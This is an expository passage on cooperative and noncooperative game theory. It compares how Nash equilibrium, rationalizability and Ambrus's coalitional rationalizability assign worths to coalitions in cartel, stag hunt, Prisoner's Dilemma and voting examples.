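The three assumptions all give different results in Bernheim's game. If the row player plays a4, she gets 10 against b4 and 0 otherwise. If she plays a2, she gets 0 against b4 and at least 3 otherwise. She can guarantee herself an average of about 2.3, but no more, by playing a4 with probability 3/13 and a2 otherwise. The column player can guarantee himself only 0, since every strategy of his gives him 0 or less against a4.

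A player who knows the other's payoffs, and knows that the other is rational, need not guard against every strategy. Once the deletion procedure has removed b4 and a4, the row player can guarantee herself 3 by playing a2, and the column player can guarantee himself 3 by playing b2. Common knowledge of rationality therefore raises the payoff that the row player can guarantee from about 2.3 to 3, and the column player's from 0 to 3. Each also gets 3 in equilibrium, but neither has to choose the safe strategy. If they play a1 and b1, which are both rationalizable, the column player gets 7 and the row player gets 0, less than she could have guaranteed without knowing anything about him.

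## Cartels that choose quantities and cartels that choose prices

Economists often need to know a coalition's worth when firms merge or form a cartel, a group that sets its members' outputs or prices jointly. The two standard models are Cournot's (1838), in which firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on their total output, and Bertrand's (1883), in which firms choose prices and customers decide how much to buy. For three firms choosing quantities, Nash equilibrium gives every cartel a worth, but rationalizability leaves some worths undefined. If three firms sell slightly different goods and choose prices, each cartel's worth can be the same under both concepts.

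### Three firms that choose quantities

Suppose three identical firms make the same good at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If total output exceeds 12, the price is negative, so the firms lose money on every unit.

Each side in this market is either a separate firm or a cartel. If the other sides produce *r* in total, a side that produces *q* earns *q*(12 − *q* − *r*), so its best response is (12 − *r*)/2. With *k* sides, each side produces 12/(*k* + 1) in the only Nash equilibrium, and the price is also 12/(*k* + 1).

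| Sides | Output of each | Price | Worth of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (all three firms together) | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Two (a pair and an outsider) | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Three (all separate) | 3 | 3 | 9 |

If two firms merge and the third stays out, the merging firms' joint profit falls from 18 to 16. The outsider's profit rises from 9 to 16, while each merged firm gets 8, so every firm would prefer the other two to merge.

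These worths are not superadditive, as Ray and Vohra's formula implied, despite Chan's argument that merged players can keep playing as before. If the outsider stayed at 3, the pair would cut its output from 6 to 4.5 and earn 20.25. But the outsider anticipates this and produces more, and in equilibrium each side produces 4. If the pair could publicly commit to an output before the outsider chose, it would choose 6, the outsider would respond with 3, and the pair would earn 18, so the merger would only break even.

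The preprint in which Chan makes this argument also contains a formula that contradicts it. The formula is for firms with different constant unit costs, where a cartel produces everything in its cheapest firm. In this market, the price is 12 plus the sum of the sides' unit costs, all divided by *k* + 1, and a side's worth is the square of the difference between the price and its own unit cost. With equal costs, the formula gives the worths in the table. *Non-Cooperative Representations of Cooperative Games* keeps the argument but omits the formula.

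A merger can be profitable if it closes a high-cost plant. Suppose firms 1 and 2 have no costs and firm 3 has a unit cost of 2. Firms 1 and 3 earn 14.5 in total when all three firms are separate, and 16 if they merge. Their merger is profitable whenever firm 3's unit cost is between 0.8 and 4. At a unit cost of 4, firm 3 would stop producing even without the merger.

### The same market without the equilibrium assumption

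When there are only two sides, common knowledge of rationality is enough to give the Nash worths. Each side's expected profit depends only on its own output and the output it expects from its rival, so its best response to any belief is 12 minus that expected output, all divided by 2. This is never more than 6, so the first round of deletion leaves outputs from 0 to 6.

A side that knows this expects its rival to produce between 0 and 6, so its own best response is between 3 and 6. In the next round, it expects its rival to produce between 3 and 6, so its best response is between 3 and 4.5. The following rounds leave 3.75 to 4.5 and then 3.75 to 4.125. Each interval is half as wide as the one before and contains the equilibrium output of 4, so the intervals converge to 4, which gives each side a worth of 16. Reaching exactly 4 takes infinitely many rounds, but after ten the remaining outputs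 differ by at most about 0.01.

When the three firms are separate, deletion stops after the first round. A firm can justify any output *q* between 0 and 6 by expecting each rival to produce 6 − *q*, since half of 12 − 2(6 − *q*) is *q*. Each rival can justify 6 − *q* by expecting the other two firms to produce *q* each. Every output from 0 to 6 is therefore rationalizable, whether or not beliefs may be correlated.

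Bernheim derived the same result for three or more firms, as does *Application*, a chapter of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes. Even moderate beliefs can lead to outcomes far from equilibrium. If each of three firms expects the others to produce 2 each, all three produce 4, the price is 0 and no firm earns anything.

A separate firm's profit can therefore be anything from −36, when all three firms produce 6, to 36, when it produces 6 and the others produce nothing. Because the firm has no definite worth, this market does not represent any table of worths under rationalizability.

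The conclusion that the merger loses money therefore depends on assuming equilibrium before the merger, but not after it. Common knowledge of rationality is enough to show that the merged pair would earn 16, but not that the two firms would have earned 18 apart. If all three firms had been producing 4, merging would have raised the pair's profit from 0 to 16.

### What the firms left behind do

Whether a cartel of all three firms can hold together depends on what a firm could earn by leaving, which depends on how the other two would respond. Hart and Kurz proposed two possible responses in 1983, and each gives a version of the core, the set of divisions of profit that no group can improve on by leaving. In the *γ-core*, the remaining firms split up and act separately, while in the *δ-core* they stay together as one rival cartel.

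Under Nash equilibrium, a single firm that leaves earns 9 if the other two split up and 16 if they stay together. A pair that leaves earns 16 together either way, because only one firm remains. The γ-core therefore contains every division of 36 that gives each firm at least 9, including 12 each. The δ-core is empty, because giving each firm at least 16 would require 48.

Chan proves that the γ-core is never empty for any number of firms with constant unit costs, provided that every side in every grouping produces something. Under the same conditions, the δ-core is empty if there are enough firms. With three or more firms, it is also empty if demand is high enough or their costs are close enough together. When the firms are identical, a firm leaving alone earns 144/9 = 16, while the whole cartel earns 144/4 = 36, so the cartel cannot give more than two firms what each would earn by leaving.

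The δ-core can be nonempty when firms' costs differ widely. If unit costs are 0, 2 and 4, the three firms would earn about 21.8, 7.1 and 1.8 by leaving alone, which adds up to less than the 36 they earn together. If they divide the 36 into 22, 9 and 5, no firm or pair of firms can earn more by leaving.

Chan's proof that the γ-core is never empty has a gap. It relies on the game being *convex*, meaning that a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it. The three-firm market game is not convex, because a firm adds 9 on its own but only 7 when it joins one other firm to form a pair worth 16.

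The conclusion is still true for identical firms. If *s* firms leave and *u* remain, those who leave face *u* separate rivals and together earn 144/(*u* + 2)². Their equal share of the cartel's profit is 36*s*/(*s* + *u*). This share is at least as large if *s*(*u* + 2)² ≥ 4(*s* + *u*), which simplifies to *su*² + 4*su* ≥ 4*u*. This always holds because *s* is at least 1, so an equal division is always in the γ-core. The conclusion also holds for three firms with different costs, since the worths of the three pairs never add up to more than twice the cartel's profit. For more firms with different costs, Chan's proof would need repair.

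The δ-core uses only the cartel of all firms and groupings with two sides. With constant costs, every two-sided game is dominance solvable, so the emptiness of the δ-core in the three-firm market follows from common knowledge of rationality alone. The γ-core also uses a single firm's profit against two separate rivals, which rationalizability does not determine. In a larger market, rationalizability determines the profits the γ-core needs only for groups that leave out at most one firm. The indeterminacy remains when unit costs differ, if all the firms produce in equilibrium. Producing slightly more than the equilibrium output is then a best response when the others produce slightly less, and vice versa, so a range of outputs remains rationalizable.

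If the remaining firms split up when one leaves, whether an equal division is stable therefore depends on how much a firm expects the others to produce after it leaves. It would give up its share of 12 if it expected the other two to produce less than about 5.1 in total, slightly below the 6 they produce in equilibrium.

Under Nash equilibrium, the merger result also suggests that the γ-core suits this market. Once one firm has left, the other two earn 16 in total if they stay together and 18 if they separate, so they have a reason to split up. However, this argument relies on the same undetermined profits.

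*Cooperative oligopoly games* (2011) notes that the γ-core assumes the worst case for firms that leave, because any merger among the remaining firms would raise the price for everyone. If firms that leave assign some probability to better cases, they demand more, and fewer divisions are stable. In the three-firm market, suppose a firm thinks the other two will stay together with probability *p* and expects to earn the Nash worth for whichever grouping forms. Its expected payoff from leaving is 9 + 7*p*, so an equal division is stable only if *p* is at most 3/7. *Cooperative oligopoly games with boundedly rational firms* (2012) finds that the core is nonempty for many such probabilities if the market has enough firms.

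### Three firms that choose prices

Now suppose the firms sell similar but not identical goods and choose prices between 0 and 12, again without costs. Each firm sells 12 minus its own price plus a quarter of each rival's price. A firm that raises its price loses some customers to its rivals but keeps others.

A separate firm's best price is 6 plus an eighth of the sum of its rivals' prices. Since the rivals' prices add up to between 0 and 24, the first round of deletion leaves prices from 6 to 9. The second leaves 7.5 to 8.25, and the third 7.875 to 8.0625. Each round shrinks the range to a quarter of its previous width, and prices converge to 8, so each firm sells 8 units and has a worth of 64.

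If two firms merge, each takes into account that raising its price sends customers to its partner. The pair's best price for both goods is 8 plus a sixth of the outsider's price, and the outsider's best price is 6 plus a quarter of the pair's price. The first round of deletion leaves the pair with prices from 8 to 10 and the outsider with prices from 6 to 9. The second leaves 9 to 9.5 for the pair and 8 to 8.5 for the outsider. Further rounds converge to a price of about 9.39 for the pair, which has a worth of about 132.3, and about 8.35 for the outsider, which has a worth of about 69.7. A cartel of all three charges 12 and has a worth of 216.

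Every grouping is therefore dominance solvable, and the market represents the same table under rationalizability and Nash equilibrium. The table is strictly superadditive, since two firms raise their joint profit from 128 to 132.3 by merging, and a pair and an outsider raise theirs from 202 to 216. When two firms merge, the outsider again gains more than either of them.

Both cores contain the equal division of 72 each. A single firm that leaves the cartel earns 64 if the other two split up and 69.7 if they stay together. A pair that leaves earns 132.3, less than the 144 it receives under equal division. These conclusions require only common knowledge of rationality.

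The model needs an explicit upper limit on prices. Any finite limit of at least 8 leads separate firms to a price of 8, though a higher limit takes more rounds of elimination. Without a limit, every price from 8 upwards is rationalizable. A firm can charge 9 if it expects its rivals to charge 12 each, they can charge 12 if they expect 24, and so on without end. Real customers would stop buying long before that, so some limit is reasonable.

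### Substitutes and complements

In the quantity market, a firm's best response is to produce less when its rivals produce more, so the firms' choices are *strategic substitutes*. In the price market, a firm's best response is to raise its price when its rivals raise theirs, so the choices are *strategic complements*.

This difference explains why the merger is profitable in the price market but not in the quantity market. If the outsider did not react, the pair would earn 20.25 in the quantity market and about 130.7 in the price market, more than the 18 and 128 its members earned in total before merging. But in the quantity market the outsider responds to the pair's lower output by producing more, which cuts the pair's profit to 16. In the price market it responds to the pair's higher prices by raising its own, which increases the pair's profit to 132.3.

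When outputs are strategic substitutes, firms can also justify outputs far from equilibrium. Each of three firms produces little if it expects the others to produce a lot, and a lot if it expects them to produce little, so high and low outputs can justify each other even when there is only one equilibrium. This cycle cannot arise when prices are strategic complements, because firms that expect high prices charge high prices. Since each grouping has only one equilibrium, the result of Milgrom and Roberts then implies that each firm has only one rationalizable price.

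The prices remain complements after the merger, although in principle a merger could change that. Raising any one price makes it more profitable for the pair to raise each of the others.

Games with only two sides that choose quantities are a special case, which *On the Dominance Solvability of Large Cournot Games* (Börgers and Janssen, 1995) traces to work by Xavier Vives. If one side's choice is measured by how little it produces, its best response rises with the other side's output, so the game has strategic complements. This does not work with three sides, because reversing the measure for side 1 changes its relation to sides 2 and 3 but leaves those two as strategic substitutes for each other.

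### Identical goods

Price competition alone does not give every coalition a definite worth. In Chan's version, firms make identical goods at different unit costs, all customers buy from the cheapest seller, and a firm produces only if the price exceeds its unit cost. The side with the lowest cost then sells at the unit cost of its lowest-cost rival.

When firms 1, 2 and 3 have unit costs of 0, 2 and 4 and total sales are 12 minus the price, firm 1 charges 2 and earns 20, while the others earn nothing. If firms 1 and 2 merge, they charge 4 and earn 32. If firms 1 and 3 merge, firm 2 still keeps the price at 2 and the pair earns 20. A merger of firms 2 and 3 earns nothing, and a merger of all three earns 36. A merger of outsiders never changes a coalition's worth, so these worths form a characteristic function.

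Chan uses the table to calculate the *Shapley value*, which pays each firm the average amount it adds over all orders in which the firms could join. It gives the three firms about 27.3, 7.3 and 1.3. Chan proves that in this model the Shapley value always pays lower-cost firms more and lies in the core.

Rationalizability does not determine the values in this table either. Suppose that prices are in whole cents. Firm 2 can rationally charge 5 if it expects firm 1 to charge 2, since it could not make a profit at any price low enough to sell. Firm 1 can rationally charge 2 if it expects firm 2 to charge 2.01. If firm 1 instead expects firm 2 to charge 5, it charges 4.99 and earns nearly 35 if it is right. Its profit could therefore be 20 or nearly 35, so it has no definite worth.

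Equal costs can restore a definite answer. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, two firms have no costs, and their total sales equal 1 minus the lower price. If they may charge 0, every price is rationalizable, because no price earns anything against a rival that charges 0. If they must charge at least one cent, the first round of deletion removes every price above 50 cents, and each later round lowers the highest remaining price by one cent, so only one cent is left after 50 rounds. Here the worth depends on whether the lowest allowed price is zero or one cent.

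### Many firms

With many firms, equilibrium in the quantity market comes close to perfect competition, in which firms take the price as given. Börgers and Janssen asked whether common knowledge of rationality leads to the same result.

Börgers and Janssen distinguish two ways of enlarging a market. If the number of firms grows while the number of customers stays the same, every output from zero to the monopoly output is rationalizable once there are enough firms. When customers multiply along with firms, a large market is dominance solvable if and only if a *cobweb process* converges. Börgers and Janssen prove this for firms with rising marginal costs, apart from some borderline cases. In a cobweb process, firms produce whatever would be most profitable at last period's price, and this period's price then adjusts until customers buy the whole output.

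For example, suppose there are *N* firms and *N* equal groups of customers, the price is 12 minus the firms' average output, and producing *q* costs *kq*²/2. If average output rises by one unit, the price falls by 1 and each firm cuts its next output by 1/*k*, so the cobweb process converges if *k* is greater than 1. The game is dominance solvable for any number of firms if *k* is 2, but only for five or fewer if *k* is 0.5.

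With a fixed number of customers, costs must rise faster to have the same effect. If the price is 12 minus total output and *k* is 2, the game is dominance solvable with four firms but not with five.

Börgers and Janssen also show that in these markets a Nash equilibrium is the only rationalizable outcome exactly when firms that learn from past outputs always reach it. So learning can't justify assuming equilibrium where reasoning alone doesn't lead to it. Learning also fails in the three-firm market with no costs. If every firm starts by producing 2 and then chooses its best response to the others' previous outputs, all three alternate between 4 and 2 and never settle on the equilibrium output of 3.

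### Mergers and unequal firms

*Rationalizability and efficiency in an asymmetric Cournot oligopoly* (Desgranges and Gauthier, 2016) studies how ownership affects the range of rationalizable outputs. In the model, firms own different numbers of identical plants, and each plant's marginal cost rises with its output. A merger pools two firms' plants, which gives the same result as treating the firms as a coalition.

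Let *b* be the amount by which a firm cuts its output when its rivals raise their total output by one unit. Desgranges and Gauthier prove that the market is dominance solvable if and only if the sum of *b*/(1 + *b*) over all firms is less than 1. A firm with constant costs has *b* = 1/2, so it adds 1/3 to the sum. With three such firms the sum is exactly 1, so the market just fails the condition, and with four the sum is 4/3.

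If marginal costs rise at all, a three-firm market is dominance solvable, but reaching the solution may take an unrealistic amount of reasoning. If producing *q* costs 0.05*q*², deleting dominated outputs takes more than 80 rounds to narrow each firm's output to a range of 0.1. For people who reason through only a few rounds, this market is hardly more predictable than the one without costs.

Suppose the price is 12 minus total output, the industry has 16 plants, and producing *q* in one plant costs *q*². The table compares four ways of dividing the plants.

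| Plants per firm | Sum of *b*/(1 + *b*) | Dominance solvable? | Equilibrium price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1.14 | no | 3.27 |
| 8, 4, 4 | 0.88 | yes | 3.83 |
| 13, 1, 1, 1 | 0.92 | yes | 4.19 |
| 5⅓, 5⅓, 5⅓ | 0.89 | yes | 3.77 |

With four equal firms, each firm's equilibrium output is about 2.2, but every output from 0 to 4.8 is rationalizable. If two of the firms merge, only the equilibrium remains rationalizable. Moving plants from smaller firms to a larger one has the same effect without changing the number of firms, as when the four firms have 13, 1, 1 and 1 plants. Each additional plant raises a firm's term by less than the one before, so the large firm's term rises by less than the small firms' terms fall combined.

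In this model, if a grouping has definite worths under rationalizability, so does every grouping that results from further mergers. An analyst who cannot assign worths to separate firms may therefore still be able to assign them to larger cartels. Mergers do not preserve definite worths in all games. In Aumann and Brandenburger's coin game, Matt lost his definite worth when Rowena and Colin merged.

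Concentrated ownership makes the outcome more predictable, but it also raises the equilibrium price customers pay. Desgranges and Gauthier consider a regulator who wants the highest equilibrium output among the divisions of the industry's capacity that leave only one rationalizable outcome. If total capacity is large enough, the regulator chooses a few equal firms, three in this example. They also prove that no other division has a higher output in its worst rationalizable case.

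This conclusion suits a regulator who mainly wants to avoid bad outcomes. Four equal firms would serve customers better if they reached their equilibrium, but rationalizability gives no probability that they will. Desgranges and Gauthier also use airline data to look for the effect of mergers.

### What a cartel can guarantee

The maximin payoff always gives a cartel a definite worth. The table compares this worth with those under the other two assumptions, for the quantity market without costs and the price market with differentiated goods.

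| Coalition | Quantities: guarantee | Quantities: Nash | Quantities: rationalizable | Prices: guarantee | Prices: Nash and rationalizable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, others separate | 0 | 9 | −36 to 36 | 36 | 64 |
| One firm, others merged | 0 | 16 | 16 | 36 | 69.7 |
| A pair | 0 | 16 | 16 | 96 | 132.3 |
| All three | 36 | 36 | 36 | 216 | 216 |

In the quantity market, the outsiders can produce 12 units and drive the price to zero, so no cartel of fewer than three firms can guarantee itself any profit. In the price market, the worst the outsiders can do is charge nothing. A single firm would still keep enough customers to earn 36 at a price of 6, and a pair would earn 96 at a price of 8. In both markets, carrying out the threat would leave the outsiders with no profit.

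The guarantees also don't reflect which firms are more efficient. If the firms' unit costs are 0, 2 and 4, every cartel except the full one is still guaranteed 0 in the quantity market, and the full cartel is guaranteed 36. The core therefore contains every division of 36 that gives no firm a negative amount, even one that gives nearly everything to the firm with the highest cost. The Shapley value gives each firm 12. Chan concludes that maximin worths make poor predictions for cartels and recommends Nash equilibrium instead.

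As in Bernheim's game, common knowledge of rationality can raise what a side can guarantee itself. When two sides choose quantities, a side that knows its rival will produce 4 can secure 16 by also producing 4. In the price market, a separate firm that knows its rivals will charge 8 can secure 64. But a separate firm choosing quantities against two others cannot rule out that each of them will produce 6. The price would then be zero even if the firm produced nothing, so its guarantee remains 0.

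## Groups that act together without binding contracts

A merged company can order its plants to cut output, but the members of a price-fixing cartel usually cannot enforce their deal in court. The composite games used so far leave out this difference. Without enforcement, each member chooses for herself, and the group acts together only if every member wants to do her part.

Sometimes each of them does. Suppose two hunters choose separately between stag, which takes two people to catch, and hare, which takes one.

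| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Hare | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Stag is a best response for a hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability at least 2/3, and hare is a best response if she thinks the probability is at most 2/3, so both choices are rationalizable. Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. A separate hunter therefore has no definite worth under either concept. Yet the hunters' interests don't conflict, because each gets the most she can when both hunt stag, so neither would want to switch.

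### Supported restrictions

*Coalitional Rationalizability* (Ambrus, 2006) adds this kind of common interest to rationalizability. Its coalitions rule out some of their members' strategies and leave open which of the remaining ones each member will choose. Ambrus calls the result a *restriction*, which is a shorter list of strategies for each member, with the outsiders' lists unchanged.

A restriction is *supported* if every member of the coalition prefers it in the following sense. Let *A* be the set of strategies that everyone still considers possible, and *B* the set that remains after the restriction. Let *f* be a belief over *A* to which one of the member's best responses is a strategy outside *B*. Let *g* be a belief that everybody else plays within *B*, with the same probabilities as *f* for the choices of players outside the coalition. For every such *f* and *g*, the member's expected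 payoff from a best response must be strictly higher under *g* than under *f*.

In the stag hunt, the pair can support a restriction to stag, because a hunter whose best response is hare expects 2, whereas she expects 3 if she is sure the other will hunt stag. The pair cannot support a restriction to hare, because a hunter who is sure the other will hunt hare expects only 2, less than the 3 she expects when sure the other will hunt stag. Only stag remains, which rules out the equilibrium in which both hunt hare and the mixed equilibrium in which each hunts stag with probability 2/3. Each hunter now has a definite worth of 3 and the pair is worth 6, so a contract would add nothing.

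A supported restriction is self-enforcing, because members who expect the others to comply always want to comply too. If such a member had a best response outside the restriction, the member's belief could serve as both *f* and *g*, and the definition would require a payoff to be strictly lower than itself, which is impossible.

Expecting players to keep to a restriction is harder to justify. If hunting stag alone meant losing 1,000 instead of getting 0, a hunter would need to be about 99.9% sure that the other would hunt stag before doing so herself, but the pair could still support the restriction to stag. Ambrus accepts that players have to be confident that the others reason in the same way. His players work out the restrictions privately from the payoffs, without speaking to one another, though he thinks that talking beforehand could help create the trust they need.

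### Repeating the procedure

Ambrus's procedure starts with all the strategies in a finite game, finds every coalition's supported restrictions, and keeps only the strategies that satisfy all of them. It repeats this with the remaining strategies until no coalition has anything left to exclude. The strategies left at the end are *coalitionally rationalizable*.

They are always rationalizable in the ordinary sense as well. For a coalition with one member, everybody else is an outsider, so *f* and *g* must be the same belief. The restriction can then be supported only if no belief makes an excluded strategy a best response. Single players therefore delete exactly what the ordinary procedure deletes, and larger coalitions can only delete more. (Ambrus allows correlated beliefs, so these are the strictly dominated strategies.)

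Ambrus proves that every player keeps at least one strategy in every round, even when coalitions have different interests. In the outcome a player likes best among those still possible, her strategy is a best response to what the others do, and no belief could lead her to expect a higher payoff. No coalition she belongs to can therefore support a restriction that excludes this strategy. Ambrus also shows that the order of the restrictions does not affect the result.

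Each round keeps all the best responses to the beliefs that remain possible. Any Nash equilibrium of the reduced game is therefore also a Nash equilibrium of the original game, and at least one always survives.

Group reasoning changes nothing in a dominance-solvable game, because only one profile is rationalizable. It may also change nothing in a game with many rationalizable profiles. In Bernheim's game, each player could get 7 from either corner strategy, so no coalition can exclude those strategies. The pair can't exclude the equilibrium strategies either, because a row player who thinks b1 and b3 equally likely does best with a2. The players' interests conflict too much for them to narrow the game down together, and the worth of each player alone remains undefined.

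The same is true of three firms that choose quantities and have no production costs, if they produce in whole units. Each firm could hope to produce 6 while the others produce nothing, so every restriction has to allow an output of 6. A firm that keeps to the restriction may then still face high output from its rivals, so it cannot be sure of doing better than it would outside the restriction. Every output from 0 to 6 survives.

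### What group reasoning cannot reach

*Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor and Solan, 2018) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. With an enforceable contract, the two would cooperate, as in Chan's two-player game, and get a total of 6.

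Without a binding contract, a player who expects the other to cooperate would defect, so the pair cannot support a restriction to cooperation. Cooperation is not a best response to any belief, so each player deletes it alone in the first round. Both then defect and each get a payoff of 1.

The stag hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma show two reasons why a merger may raise a pair's total. Separate players may fail to coordinate on actions that each would willingly take, or they may be unable to commit to actions that each would rather avoid. Group reasoning can remove the first problem but not the second. In the stag hunt, the pair's worth of 6 equals the sum of the players' separate worths under coalitional rationalizability. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the pair's worth exceeds the corresponding sum by 4, which is the value of enforcement.

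Cartels have the second problem. If only two firms compete in the earlier quantity market and neither has costs, each earns 18 when both produce 3. But a firm that expects its rival to produce 3 would produce 4.5 and earn 20.25. So both produce 4 and earn 16, even if they understand their common interest.

### A vote among three people

In Ambrus's first example, two players can decide the outcome for a third. Three voters can replace the status quo with A or B if two of them vote for the same alternative, and each can also stay at home. Each voter gets 2 from her favourite outcome, 1 from the next and 0 from the worst, and voting lowers her payoff by 0.2.

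| | Favourite | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | status quo |
| Voter 2 | A | status quo | B |
| Voter 3 | B | status quo | A |

Every outcome occurs in some Nash equilibrium. Voters 1 and 2 may vote for A, voters 1 and 3 may vote for B, or everyone may stay home because a single vote would be wasted.

Voter 3 never votes for A, since voting itself lowers her payoff and A is her worst outcome. Once everyone knows this, voters 1 and 2 can be sure of 1.8 each if both vote for A. Neither can expect more than 1 from any other choice, whatever she believes about voter 3. They can therefore support a restriction to voting for A, and voter 3 then abstains. The one remaining profile is a Nash equilibrium, although nobody assumed that the voters' expectations were correct.

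The same method can fill in a table of worths. If the voters can transfer money, deleting strictly dominated plans is enough to derive the groupings with a contract.

| Grouping | Worth of each coalition |
|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 1.8, 1.8, 0 |
| {1, 2}, {3} | 3.6, 0 |
| {1, 3}, {2} | 2.6, 0 |
| {2, 3}, {1} | 2, 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 3.6 |

Group reasoning gives the first row definite worths, whereas Nash equilibrium and ordinary rationalizability would not. With group reasoning, voters 1 and 2 would gain nothing from a contract with each other.

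Contracts between other pairs of voters would upset this outcome. Voters 1 and 3 together get 1.8 when voters 1 and 2 choose A, but a binding agreement to vote for B would raise this to 2.6, so voter 3 could pay voter 1 to switch. The core is empty because the three pairs can secure amounts that sum to 8.2, while all three voters together have at most 3.6 to divide. Since each voter belongs to two pairs, any division gives the pairs at most 7.2 in total. Without contracts, voter 1 has no reason to believe that voter 3 would pay after the vote, so the outcome is A.

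### Strong and coalition-proof equilibrium

The older way to allow for groups is to start from an equilibrium and ask whether any group would leave it. In 1959 Robert Aumann proposed *strong Nash equilibrium*, a strategy profile from which no coalition can make all its members better off by changing their strategies while everyone else's stay fixed. Nash equilibrium requires this only for coalitions of one player.

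Few games have a strong Nash equilibrium, in which no coalition can deviate in a way that benefits all its members. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players would jointly switch from mutual defection to cooperation, but each would then gain by defecting alone. With *n* players, the equilibrium must hold against 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, or 1,023 for ten players. *On Existence of Equilibrium Under Social Coalition Structures* (2019) considers an even stricter test, in which a coalition deviates if some members gain and none lose, and suggests counting only the coalitions that could realistically form. For example, two people may be able to talk but belong to institutions that keep them from joining forces. A simpler compromise is the *t-strong* equilibrium described in *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024), which only has to hold against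 coalitions of up to *t* players.

Contracts can also create a strong equilibrium where none existed. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) studies agreements that make cooperation a strong equilibrium of the many-player Prisoner's Dilemma. Such a contract must be attractive enough that no group would rather refuse it and share the gains from its own private contract.

In 1987 Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston dropped the assumption that a coalition can carry out any switch it likes. Under their *coalition-proof Nash equilibrium*, a group's switch rules out an outcome only if no smaller group within it would then make a credible switch of its own. Credibility is defined first for single players, then for pairs, then for groups of three, and so on. In a two-player game, the coalition-proof equilibria are the Nash equilibria for which no other Nash equilibrium is better for both players.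 Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is coalition-proof, because if the pair switched to cooperation, each player would then gain by defecting.

The payoffs below have the structure of another of Ambrus's examples. Players 1 and 2 each choose the first or second option, and player 3 chooses C1 or C2.

| Players 1 and 2 | Player 3 chooses C1 | Player 3 chooses C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both first | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
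| Both second | 3, 3, −1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| One of each | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If players 1 and 2 both choose the first option and player 3 chooses C1, nobody wants to change alone. But players 1 and 2 do better together with the second option, whatever player 3 does. They can support a restriction to that option, player 3 replies with C2, and everyone gets 1 instead of 2. All three are worse off because two of them can pursue a common gain, which Ambrus compares to the Prisoner's Dilemma. A contract signed by all three would restore the payoffs of 2.

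The game has no strong Nash equilibrium, because players 1 and 2 would leave the outcome that gives each player 2, and all three would leave the one that gives each player 1. The outcome that gives each player 1 is coalition-proof, because if all three switched back to the outcome that gives 2, players 1 and 2 would be tempted to deviate again to get 3.

Coalition-proof equilibria may also fail to exist. In Ambrus's second example, three players vote on how to divide a dollar, which they lose unless at least two vote for the same division. Each player also receives 100 dollars if all three vote for divisions that give everyone at least a quarter. Whatever division they expect, someone would get more than a quarter, and the other two could agree to take part of that share, so no agreement on an exact division is safe. But the three can support a restriction to divisions that give everyone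 at least a quarter, because the 100-dollar reward is far larger than the dollar they are dividing.

| Game | Strong Nash | Coalition-proof | Coalitionally rationalizable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | both stag | both stag | both stag |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | none | both defect | both defect |
| Three players, C1 or C2 | none | 1 each | 1 each |
| Dividing the dollar | none | none | any vote that gives everyone at least a quarter |

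Ambrus attributes the lack of solutions in some games to the requirement that players agree on a single strategy profile. Players who cannot do so may still agree on which strategies to avoid.

The concepts also differ in what they assume about beliefs. Strong and coalition-proof equilibrium start from a profile that everyone expects, so the members of a deviating group all know what the outsiders will do. Under coalitional rationalizability, members may hold different beliefs, and these may be wrong. Even so, Ambrus proves that every strong Nash equilibrium uses only coalitionally rationalizable strategies.

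A coalition-proof equilibrium may use strategies that are not coalitionally rationalizable. Ambrus constructs a three-player game in which all the players would prefer to keep to their first two strategies, whichever of these each then played. But no profile of those strategies is coalition-proof, so the coalition-proof equilibrium is a worse profile in which all three play their third strategies. He proves that coalition-proof equilibria in pure strategies are always coalitionally rationalizable if every smaller game formed by deleting strategies also has a coalition-proof equilibrium. His objection is serious for anyone who wants to use the concept to assign worths to coalitions, since a game may have a unique coalition-proof equilibrium only because a better part of the game has none.

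### What is a coalition's best response?

Common knowledge of rationality justifies the ordinary deletion procedure. In *Theories of Coalitional Rationality* (2009), Ambrus proposes a similar justification for the group version, using *common certainty* in place of common knowledge. Being certain of something means giving it probability one. Under his definition, a strategy is coalitionally rationalizable if it is consistent with every player being rational and with common certainty that every coalition is rational.

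Ambrus then defines when a coalition is rational. A single player responds to her own belief, but the members of a coalition may hold different beliefs, and even members with the same beliefs may want different outcomes. He therefore defines a coalition's response to a set of possible beliefs. If its members are commonly certain that play will stay within some set of strategies, the response is the smaller set they would all agree to stay within. A coalition is rational if its members always choose strategies in its response.

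This leaves open which smaller sets they would agree to, and several answers are plausible. One is easy to check but conflicts with individual rationality. It requires every outcome within the restriction to give each member a higher payoff than every outcome outside it, holding outsiders' choices fixed. In Battigalli's game with three rows and three columns, Ann drops Bottom once she has disregarded Right. But Middle alone gives her a lower payoff than Bottom against Left, so under this test she could not drop Bottom even as a coalition of one.

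Supported restrictions hold a member's belief about the outsiders fixed in the comparison, because outsiders choose in secret and cannot react to an agreement they do not observe. Ambrus shows that a version without this condition is also reasonable. The choice between the versions matters in the game with C1 and C2, where a member who is sure of C1 can expect 2 from the first option, while a member who is sure of C2 expects only 1 from the second. If the comparison mixes these beliefs, players 1 and 2 cannot rule out the first option, and the outcome that pays everyone 2 survives.

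Ambrus sets out four properties that any sensible response should have:

- It includes every member's best responses to beliefs that fit the agreement.
- It excludes strategies that are never a best response for the member concerned.
- An agreement that suits the members when many outcomes are possible still suits them when fewer are.
- It includes each member's best response to her most optimistic belief.

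Every definition with these properties leaves each player at least one strategy. Supported restrictions have these properties, and with them the assumption about common certainty leads to the same strategies as the 2006 procedure, except in games with exact ties in payoffs. But a definition under which coalitions only delete their members' bad individual choices also has these properties, and it gives ordinary rationalizability. The four properties therefore do not determine how much group reasoning adds.

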